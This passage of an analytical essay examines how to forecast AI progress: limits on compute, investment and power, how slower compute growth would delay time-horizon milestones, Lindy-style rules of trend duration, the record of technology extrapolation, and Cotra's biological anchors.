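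Growth since 2020 has been slower than OpenAI's trend but still fast. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six. The largest run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the record by then would have been about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, more than 50,000 times Grok 4's total.

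Those who expected compute growth to slow were right. Some of them also argued that AI would enter a "winter" of little progress unless AGI arrived by about 2025, but slower growth didn't mean little progress. The compute used in the largest training run still grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, and better training methods got more out of each unit of compute. Lohn and Musser made the milder argument that researchers would have to shift partly from compute towards algorithms and specialised applications. Algorithms did improve, but developers kept scaling up compute as well.

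The price calculation could show only that one growth rate had to end. To conclude that AI progress would halt, a forecaster would also need to know what growth rate would follow and how much progress depends on compute.

### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. At that rate, a training run in 2030 could use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. GPT-4's training run was larger than GPT-2's by about the same factor. Epoch AI judged that such a run would probably be feasible, and estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow. It measured chips in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

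| Constraint | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest run allowed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across a US network of sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

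Latency is the unavoidable delay in each step of training. A larger model needs more sequential steps, and beyond some point extra chips can't shorten the sequence. The limit latency sets is well above the target, and Epoch AI expected power to limit growth first, followed by chips.

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 chips that needed 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 GW. Epoch AI didn't expect any single site to have that much power, so a developer would probably have to spread the run over several.

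Readers can check the data estimate with the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's range runs from less than half that amount to more than 20 times it, partly because it includes images, audio and video. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* gives a more pessimistic forecast, that natural text will run out around the end of the decade.

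The conclusion "likely feasible" depends on the middle of these ranges, since the low estimates for power, chips and data all fall short of the target. If power allowed only 10^28 FLOP, the largest run would be a twentieth of the target size, and fourfold annual growth would have to end around 2028, a little over two years early. Epoch AI also left open whether anyone would choose to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

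### Spending in late 2026

So far, companies have chosen to spend the money. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan capital spending of up to $828 billion in 2026, much of it on chips and data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the first four companies' spending in the third quarter at more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

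The companies' cash flow from operations has not kept up with their capital spending. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by five hyperscalers was growing at 70% a year and their operating cash flow at 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter, and it did so roughly on schedule. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five companies he covers, all but Microsoft, spent more on capital investment that quarter than their operations brought in. For Fitzgerald's four companies, the cash left over after capital spending in the past twelve months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year before.

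The companies can still fund growth because they are profitable and can borrow, sell shares or use their reserves. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet had already raised $85 billion by selling shares. But growth now depends on lenders and investors as well as the companies' managers, and investors can change their minds quickly. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly over AI spending and partly over a poor forecast from Intel.

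Analysts do not expect spending to keep growing at 70% a year. A chart by the investment company Vanguard, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, shows spending of $777 billion in 2026, then about $1.1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. At a 70% growth rate, spending would reach about $6.5 trillion in 2030, or around 6% of the world's present annual output. The consensus could easily be too low, since the four companies Fitzgerald follows raised their total guidance for 2026 from about $640 billion in January to over $720 billion by October. Still, anyone who extends the compute trend to 2030 is assuming that spending will be several times what analysts expect.

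Leading developers can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute each year while the world total tripled. If both companies started from a combined 20% share and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total kept tripling, they would use about 80% of the total within five years. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it by 2029.

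That lower rate is realistic. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share, fourfold growth would require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. It doesn't predict a "wall", because even flat spending adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

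### Chips and power in late 2026

Companies can't immediately buy chips or electricity that suppliers aren't ready to provide. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) slides from June, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), list shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, computer memory and advanced chip packaging. Despite the surge in investment, the agency has kept its outlook for data centres' electricity demand in 2030 close to the one from 2025.

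The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity that year. It projects that the electricity used by AI-focused data centres will triple by 2030, which is growth of about 1.25-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of chips improved about 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. If both figures hold, the total compute of AI data centres will grow only about 1.6-fold a year. For compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year with the same growth in electricity, chip efficiency would have to double every year. Either one of these forecasts is wrong, or the growth of compute will slow well before 2030.

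Growth in the largest data centres shows no clear slowdown yet. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Amazon built one former record holder for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It has about 1.1 GW of power capacity and cost $35 billion. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

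Larger sites also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a build time of one to three years for a very large data centre. One planned Meta site of more than 1.5 GW would take four or five years. These delays make the near future easier to forecast, because the capacity available in 2027 and much of 2028 is already under construction or on order. Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September. A forecast for 2030, however, depends on sites that companies have not yet decided to build.

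*AI in 2030*, which Epoch AI published in September 2025, argued that growth in compute, investment, data and energy could continue until 2030. It named investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. By May 2026, Epoch AI was calling compute scaling unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". The two statements are compatible, since growth can be physically possible but too expensive, but forecasters often quote only the first.

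### From slower compute to a later date

How much would slower compute growth delay a milestone? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a formula for METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

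dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If a company increases its training and experimental compute in step, then

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% of extra training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The two growth rates are therefore proportional, with a multiplier of about 0.89.

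If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 4^0.89, or about 3.4, so it doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's original trend. If compute only doubles each year, its logarithm grows half as fast, and the horizon takes 14 months to double.

For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in 2025. On those figures, compute follows its past trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. Compared with the simple trend, this would delay a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80% success by seven years. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter today, so more of its doublings fall in the slow period.

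To test the formula, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family used nearly the same algorithms, so differences in horizon should come from compute. On logarithmic axes, horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line, with similar slopes in both families, but it levelled off slightly for the largest models. When they allowed for this levelling off, the delays became longer, increasing from two years to seven for a one-week horizon.

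The model's main weakness is its assumption that experimental compute alone determines algorithmic progress. Researchers' labour also matters, and OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Including human labour changes the result very little, since halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do the research themselves could change the result a great deal, but the model's assumptions exclude them. The contribution of algorithms is also poorly measured. The paper's central estimate is a 3.5-fold gain each year, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold.

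The horizon is now growing faster than it did in the history behind the formula. At the latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, it grows tenfold a year. With compute growing four- or fivefold a year, the formula's multiplier would have to be 1.4 to 1.7 instead of 0.89 to match that. METR reported week-long tasks in November 2026, before even the old trend would have reached them. The paper's dates are therefore too late, but this doesn't refute its claim that slower compute growth means slower progress, because that slowdown has not happened yet.

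A slowdown delays only the milestones still ahead when it begins. At the current pace, the horizon reaches one month in mid-2027, so a slowdown in 2028 would not affect that date. At the same pace, it would reach 125 years, which is 12.6 doublings beyond METR's November result, around September 2030. If the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, it would reach 125 years in mid-2033, nearly three years later. Anyone who cites compute limits against a short forecast therefore has to show that the limits will apply before the forecast date.

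### Was the recent speed-up a one-time gain?

The faster trend since 2024 may have come from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning (RL). RL was easy to scale up while it used little compute, which is why *METR Time Horizons* expected the faster growth to be temporary. Suppose that RL starts at 1% of the compute used for pretraining and that this ratio rises tenfold a year. After two years, RL uses as much compute as pretraining. From then on, RL compute can't grow much faster than the developer's total compute budget, and the extra growth in ability should fade.

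The basic reasoning is sound because no input can take more than 100% of the budget, but the date of the slowdown is less certain. It depends on RL's current share of the budget, which companies rarely publish, and on how efficiently they use that share.

Growth in the 50% horizon has not slowed yet. The essay predicts that the doubling time will return to seven months in 2027. If the horizon is still doubling every four months at the end of that year, the prediction will have failed, and either RL had more room to grow than the essay assumed or something else has replaced RL as the source of growth.

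The second possibility weakens any argument that progress will slow because one input has run out. The essay points out that progress sped up in 2024 without faster growth in compute, which suggests that it depends less on compute than people had believed. A forecaster who had looked only at pretraining in 2023 would have missed the speed-up. Similar gains may appear again, but a forecaster who relies on one should say so and give its probability. *Slowdown After 2028* describes a scenario without one, in which RL mostly brings out abilities that pretraining has already created, compute growth slows to between a third and a quarter of its present pace after 2027–2029, and the next stretch of progress could take decades.

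Software can also get more work out of existing chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying compute grew only 2.6-fold. The extra capacity helps developers serve more customers and run more attempts, but it doesn't show how much more capable the next model will be.

### Pricing a forecast

Before accepting a forecast that extends a trend, a reader can ask which input drives the trend, what that input would cost by the forecast date, and who would pay. For example, a forecast might claim that AI will reach some milestone in 2030 because the leading developers' spending on compute will keep growing at its present rate.

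Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, and that this spending has been growing fourfold annually.

| Third quarter of | Annual rate of compute spending |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $40 billion |
| 2027 | $160 billion |
| 2028 | $640 billion |
| 2029 | $2.6 trillion |
| 2030 | $10 trillion |

Anthropic's customers have paid for much of the growth so far. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and investors have added more money. But the 2029 figure is more than twice what analysts expect all the hyperscalers together to invest that year for all their customers, and the 2030 figure is roughly a tenth of the world's present output. Unless AI has transformed the economy by then, nobody could pay that much, and the growth rate will have to fall before the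 forecast date.

The forecaster can fix the claim by assuming slower growth in compute after 2028 and recalculating the date, or by naming another input that will make up the difference. A forecast for late 2027 doesn't need this fix, because it would require spending of about $160 billion a year and suppliers are already building much of the capacity.

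## How long to expect a trend to last when its causes are unknown

A forecaster needs some expectation of how long a trend will continue even when its causes are unknown. Prices and delivery dates help a forecaster check whether the supply of chips and power stations will keep up, but there is no such information for new training methods, and nobody can look up how many are left to find.

When a trend's causes are unknown, people often fall back on the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". It is true, because no physical quantity can grow forever, but it can't be used to predict when growth will end. Of two quantities that start at the same level, one might double three more times before levelling off and the other 30 times. The slogan fits both, although the second ends up over 100 million times higher. In an epidemic the slogan is useful because population size sets a ceiling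 that forecasters can estimate.

### As long again as it has already lasted

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to the slogan in May 2026. He thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it. Failing that, he recommends Lindy's Law, which says to expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old, so by default he expects it to last another seven. He puts the chance of it ending within two years at 22%.

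The 22% assumes that durations follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. The chance that a trend of age t₀ will reach a total age of t is then

S(t) = t₀ / t

A seven-year-old trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years and an even chance of lasting another seven. The same formula gives the chance that the trend will last long enough to reach a threshold. That chance is 7/11, or 64%, if the threshold is four years away and 7/17, or 41%, if it is ten years away, so the rule gives little support for extending a seven-year trend for another decade.

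Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but under this distribution seven years is the median time left. The mean is infinite, because a few trends last enormously long. Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that the exponent has to be 2 for the mean time left to equal the trend's age. The chance of lasting two more years is then (7/9)², or 60%, so the chance of the trend ending within two years rises from 22% to 40%. We can't determine the exponent from what we know about AI, and Alexander admits that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean here.

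### Gott's rule and its critics

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, published a version of the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He had first tried it in 1969 on a visit to the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. If he had come at a random moment in the Wall's existence, there was a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half. At the start of that half, the Wall's remaining life would be three times its age, and at the end it would be a third of its age. Gott therefore estimated a 50% chance that the Wall would last another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

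The rule's 95% range for how much longer a trend will last runs from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) checked the rule against the 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper on the rule appeared, and it held for about 94.5% of them. The rule is well calibrated in that sense, but its ranges are very wide. It predicts that a seven-year-old trend will last between nine more weeks and 273 more years.

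Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that half of all things in progress at a random moment are in the first half of their lives. He objects that this doesn't tell us how long one particular thing will last when we know its age. About half the dogs in a large random group will live to twice their present age, but a 12-year-old dog doesn't have an even chance of reaching 24. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to members of his department. For each of the six that were over ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favor, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

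Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that the rule should be tested on all 24. Ord shows why both men have a point. If we guess that every member of a population has as many years left as it has already lived, half of the guesses will be too high and half too low, whatever the true lifespans. But the guesses will be far too low for puppies and far too high for old dogs. Someone forecasting AI has a single trend of known age, as Caves had with each dog he bet on.

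Once something's age is known, its chance of lasting longer depends on how long such things usually last. Caves shows that Gott's rule gives the right answer only if lifespans have no typical length, which formally means that the probability density of a total duration T is proportional to 1/T². He concludes that the rule is the best choice when no time scale can be identified and shouldn't be used otherwise. AI progress has some identifiable time scales, such as how long it takes to build a data centre and how many years spending can keep quadrupling.

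The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment in its life is also doubtful. Gott would not apply his rule at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. With trends, the bias is toward observing them late, because people rarely publish charts of trends that ended after six months. Suppose forecasters notice only trends that have lasted at least five years. They could then have been watching a seven-year-old trend for only two years, so by Gott's argument its median remaining life is two years.

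A better defence of the rule doesn't assume that we are observing the trend at a random moment. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but we don't know what that chance is. Each year the trend survives is evidence that the chance is low. If every value from 0 to 100% was equally plausible at the start, then after the trend has survived n years, a formula from the mathematician Laplace gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that it ends in the next year. After seven years, that is 1/9 for the coming year and, if the trend survives it, 1/10 for the year after. The chance that the trend ends within two years is therefore 20%, close to Alexander's 22%.

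This defence fails if a trend's chance of ending rises quickly with age. Ord finds that a version of the rule still holds when the yearly chance of ending rises as a power of time, but not when it rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age. The chance of ending may rise in much the same way for a trend that needs several times as much money every year.

Deciding when the trend began is also difficult. Alexander says to count from the last time it changed shape. Epoch AI dates the latest speed-up to 2024, so when Alexander wrote, the current pace was about two years old rather than seven. The chance of another change within two years is then 50%. That change could be a further acceleration, so the chance of a stall is below 50%.

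| Assumption | Chance of an end or change within two years | Median time left |
|---|---|---|
| Trend began in 2019, exponent of 1 (Alexander) | 22% | 7 years |
| Trend began in 2019, exponent of 2 | 40% | 2.9 years |
| Forecasters notice only trends over five years old | 50% | 2 years |
| Trend began with the change of pace in 2024 | 50% | 2 years |

The rule is still useful against overconfidence. Someone who knows only the slogan could not be 90% sure, under any of these assumptions, that AI progress will stall within two years. But almost any real knowledge gives a better estimate, as one of Gott's own examples shows. In May 1993 Bill Clinton had been US president for 127 days. Based on that number alone, the 95% range for his remaining time in office was 3 to 4,953 days. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed the range to 72 to 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional limit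 and the chances of re-election, death or removal narrowed it to 226 to 2,796. Clinton left after a further 2,795 days. All three ranges included that figure, but the upper end of the first was over 1,500 times its lower end, compared with about 12 times for the last.

### How well extrapolation has worked for other technologies

Past trends in other technologies provide more evidence than the age of a single trend. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses yearly costs for 62 products, from beer and industrial chemicals to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. The paper tests forecasting formulas by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from earlier years of data and scoring them against later years. Epoch AI used a similar method for AI capabilities.

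Nagy and colleagues tried six formulas. Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of the total number of units ever produced, did best. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, did nearly as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. A formula that combined them fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

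Forecasts further into the future had larger errors under every formula. For example, the team used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. For 2020 they expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The extra ten years widened the range from a factor of 4 to a factor of more than 25.

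If a forecast based on production gives the same date as one based on time, their agreement is weak confirmation. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one kind of forecast missed, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went further and worked out how large the errors should be. They treat a trend as a steady drift with random shocks:

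y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, and the shocks are random with a standard deviation of K. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the cost one year, the cost doesn't tend to return to the fitted line. A forecast should therefore start from the latest value rather than from that line.

They tested the model on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts, each based on only six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew further ahead much as the model predicted, but squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if each year's shock were independent. Allowing neighbouring years to have similar shocks accounted for the difference. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make extrapolation useless. There was some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast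 more than 11 years ahead.

This record makes extrapolation look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full period, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

### Five years ahead from seven years of data

If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

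K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to measure the drift. Seven yearly figures contain six changes, so m = 6. For a five-year forecast, the part in brackets is 5 + 25/6, or about 9.2. The 5 comes from shocks that haven't happened yet, and more data can't reduce it. The other 4.2 comes from having measured the drift on so few years. At ten years ahead, the two parts are 10 and 16.7, so the uncertain slope becomes the larger problem.

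When neighbouring shocks resemble each other, the variance becomes

K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

where θ measures the resemblance. Farmer and Lafond found that θ = 0.63 matched the real errors. The variance is then about 15.2 × K², which makes the standard error 3.9 × K. Because K is also estimated from only six changes, the errors follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which gives large errors more weight than a normal distribution does. An 80% range extends 1.48 standard errors, or about 5.7 × K, in each direction. The formula is only approximate with so little data.

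The table applies it to three technologies, using the drift and noise that Farmer and Lafond measured for each.

| Technology | K | Central forecast after five years | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.15 | Cost falls 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold rise to 3.9-fold fall |
| Transistors | 0.24 | Cost falls 12-fold | 3-fold to 48-fold fall |
| DNA sequencing | 0.83 | Cost falls 67-fold | 1.8-fold rise to 7,900-fold fall |

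Even for transistors, a famous example of a steady trend, the top of the range is 16 times the bottom. If costs kept falling at the slowest rate in the range, the 12-fold improvement expected in five years would take about 11 years.

The same arithmetic works for any quantity that follows a drift with shocks, not just costs. If METR's time horizon has a long-run doubling time of 196 days and the same noise as transistor costs, the 80% range after five years is four doublings wide, or just over two years in dates. With the noise of DNA sequencing costs, it is nearly 14 doublings wide, or more than seven years. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval about two years wide for the arrival of a one-month horizon, which is reasonable if AI progress is as steady as the fall in transistor costs was. That assumption may be optimistic, because faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks in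 Farmer and Lafond's data, and the time horizon has grown faster than the cost of any of their 53 technologies fell.

### Solar panels and fast aircraft

Farmer and Lafond warn that production is more likely than cost to stray from an exponential trend. For example, a forecast that extrapolated nuclear power's growth up to 1980 would have been far too high. This matters for AI because spending and computing capacity are more like production than cost.

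Solar deployment is the best-known case of growth continuing after forecasters expected it to end. *Beyond 2050* (2025), a study of the future need to replace solar and wind equipment, notes that the International Energy Agency's scenarios have consistently underestimated the growth of solar capacity. Astral Codex Ten describes a chart by A.E. Hoekstra in which successive editions of the forecasts show new installations levelling off, while the actual number keeps rising.

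Extending the curve did not work either. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown 42.5% a year for three decades, and that at this rate it would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. They offered this as a point of comparison rather than a firm prediction, and solar will fall well short of it. Growth continued for much longer than the agency expected, but more slowly than before. *Beyond 2050* also assumes that growth will end at some point, so it models solar capacity with a logistic curve.

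Airspeed records rose for almost 73 years, as each new kind of engine took over from one that had reached its limits. The rise ended in July 1976, when a US Air Force SR-71 reached 3,530 km/h, and no crewed jet aircraft has officially flown faster since. Someone who knew only the age of the trend at that point would have expected about 73 more years of records and given a 1.4% chance that they would end within a year. Alexander suggests that an engineer could have calculated the limit of the last engine type, and that an economist could have seen that no country had enough reason to pay for the next one.

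Neither case settles how reliable the Lindy rule is, because an event with a 1.4% chance under the rule will sometimes happen even if the rule is sound. Alexander also chose solar for a list of trends that forecasters wrongly expected to flatten. Because the list includes only wrong forecasts, it can't show how often such forecasts are wrong. A critic could make an equally long list of trends that people extended too far, including OpenAI's compute trend of 2018.

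### Choosing what to compare AI with

The set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar is called a comparison class, and the choice of class can determine the forecast before any calculation. For example, forecasters expect the AI trend to continue if they compare it to solar power and to stop if they compare it to aircraft.

Caves gives an example from baseball. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had gone 99 seasons without winning the World Series, a drought that ended in 2016. If all we knew in 2008 was how long the drought had lasted, we would give it an even chance of lasting another 99 years. That chance falls to 3.5% if we assume the Cubs are one of 30 teams that are equally likely to win each year.

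The choice of comparison matters just as much in the data on technology. Of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond tested, 39 are chemicals or metals. A typical value of K for these is about 0.07, which gives a five-year forecast an 80% range of a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. DNA sequencing and the four kinds of electronic hardware have values from 0.24 to 0.83, which give factors from 4 to nearly 120. Nagy and colleagues similarly found that forecasting errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so choosing the comparison deserves more time than choosing the curve.

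A forecaster can limit, but not eliminate, this freedom by writing down the rule for including cases before looking at how they turned out. One such rule is "measures of computing performance that grew at least 50% a year for seven years", which includes trends that later stopped as well as the famous ones that continued. The cases should also measure the same kind of thing as the forecast. Past declines in cost are relevant to forecasting the price of running a model, but a forecast of total computing capacity needs cases about production, where growth has been less regular.

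It also helps to repeat the calculation with two or three defensible classes and report all the answers. Suppose a milestone needs the current trend to last two more years. Counting from 2019, as Alexander does, gives a 78% chance, and counting from 2024 gives 50%. Either way, the milestone is a serious possibility but far from certain. If the trend has to last ten more years, the chances fall to 41% and 17%, so anyone confident of reaching the milestone needs an argument about what will keep the trend going.

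## Checking what level would mark the milestone

Forecasters can use a trend to date a milestone only if they assume a threshold, the level on the trend that would mark the milestone. They leave this assumption unsupported more often than any other. Researchers can measure a trend using existing models, but nobody can test the AI that would replace a company's programmers until someone builds it. So forecasters either guess the threshold or infer it from something else, such as the human brain or the length of a programming project.

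### What a wrong threshold costs

In the date formula, multiplying the threshold by some factor adds the same number of doublings whether the milestone is near or far away.

| Threshold too low by a factor of | Extra doublings | Delay at 4 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
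| 100 | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |

An error in the doubling time instead shifts the forecast date by an amount that grows with the number of doublings left. If the true doubling time is 5 months rather than 4, a milestone ten doublings away comes 10 months later, but one three doublings away comes only 3 months later. The doubling time therefore matters more for distant milestones. A tenfold error in the threshold moves the date more than this 25% error in the doubling time for any milestone less than about 13 doublings away.

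A reader can also run the calculation backwards to find how wrong a threshold must be to move a date by a given amount. At 4 months per doubling, two years is six doublings, so the threshold would have to be 64 times too low to delay the date by two years. A critic who thinks the threshold should be five times higher is arguing for a delay of only about nine months.

### Thresholds taken from the brain

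Forecasters have long compared computers with the brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. For his comparison, Moravec used the number of operations the brain performs each second. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. Her milestone was transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

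Cotra used six reference points, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains what each one equates with the compute needed for training:

- The lifetime anchor uses the computation a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32.
- The evolution anchor uses all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons.
- Three neural network anchors assume a model with about the processing power of a brain, and use scaling laws to estimate how much training it would need. They differ in how long the model must wait to find out whether an action worked.
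- The genome anchor takes the size of the model from the human genome.

Cotra gave each anchor a weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all six were too low. The middle of the resulting range was around 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about a trillion times what GPT-3 used.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster now at the AI Futures Project, broke that figure down from memory in a comment on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a research note from Epoch AI. He multiplied about 10^16 FLOP per second of brain-like computation by the 10^5 seconds before the model gets feedback and the 10^14 times it needs feedback, which gives 10^35 FLOP.

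The note concludes that the second factor is too hard to measure to use in forecasting. Someone balancing a pole gets feedback in under a second, while someone running a company may wait months or years, so the factor could differ by eight orders of magnitude between the two tasks. But people learning to run a company probably also get much quicker feedback, and nobody knows how to divide the job into these shorter lessons.

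Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. In 1900, nobody could have built an aeroplane just by using more of the inputs then available, but by 1920 people could build one. This objection applies to any threshold in FLOP, because the compute a task requires depends on the approach used. Yudkowsky concluded that AI would probably come sooner than Cotra's date, since researchers would have decades to look for a better approach.

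### What went wrong with the 2050s

Cotra's headline forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander found that the main problem was her estimate of algorithmic progress, not the threshold. She had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well, but had assumed that algorithms would improve by roughly 30% a year. Later measurements put the figure at about 200%.

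Cotra based her assumption mainly on one study, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, because she expected faster progress on a narrow, well-defined test than towards transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms instead improve faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains. Cotra had written that she had studied this part of her model least.

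We can see the size of the effect by treating the threshold as a trillion times GPT-3's compute. Alexander reports that effective compute grew about 3.6-fold a year in Cotra's model, while the measured rate was 10.7-fold.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow a trillionfold | Delay if the threshold is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 22 years | 22 months |
| 10.7-fold | 12 years | 12 months |

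Correcting the growth rate brings the date forward by ten years. At the corrected rate, the threshold would have to be wrong by a factor of about ten billion to move the date as much. This simple division doesn't reproduce Cotra's own date, because her model let growth rates change over time. But when John Crox put measured growth rates into a 2023 successor to her model, he got a similar result, with the date for AGI moving from 2043 to 2030.

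Alexander also notes that the extreme anchors largely cancelled each other out. The forecast barely changes if he keeps only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized model that gets feedback after hours or days. He can't tell whether the method worked as intended or Cotra was lucky.

Most of the anchors remain untested because nobody has built transformative AI and measured how much compute it took. The exception is the lifetime anchor, which came to around 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for five years, that was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times the lifetime anchor. Grok 4 did not transform the world, so at least one plausible comparison with the brain gave a threshold that was too low.

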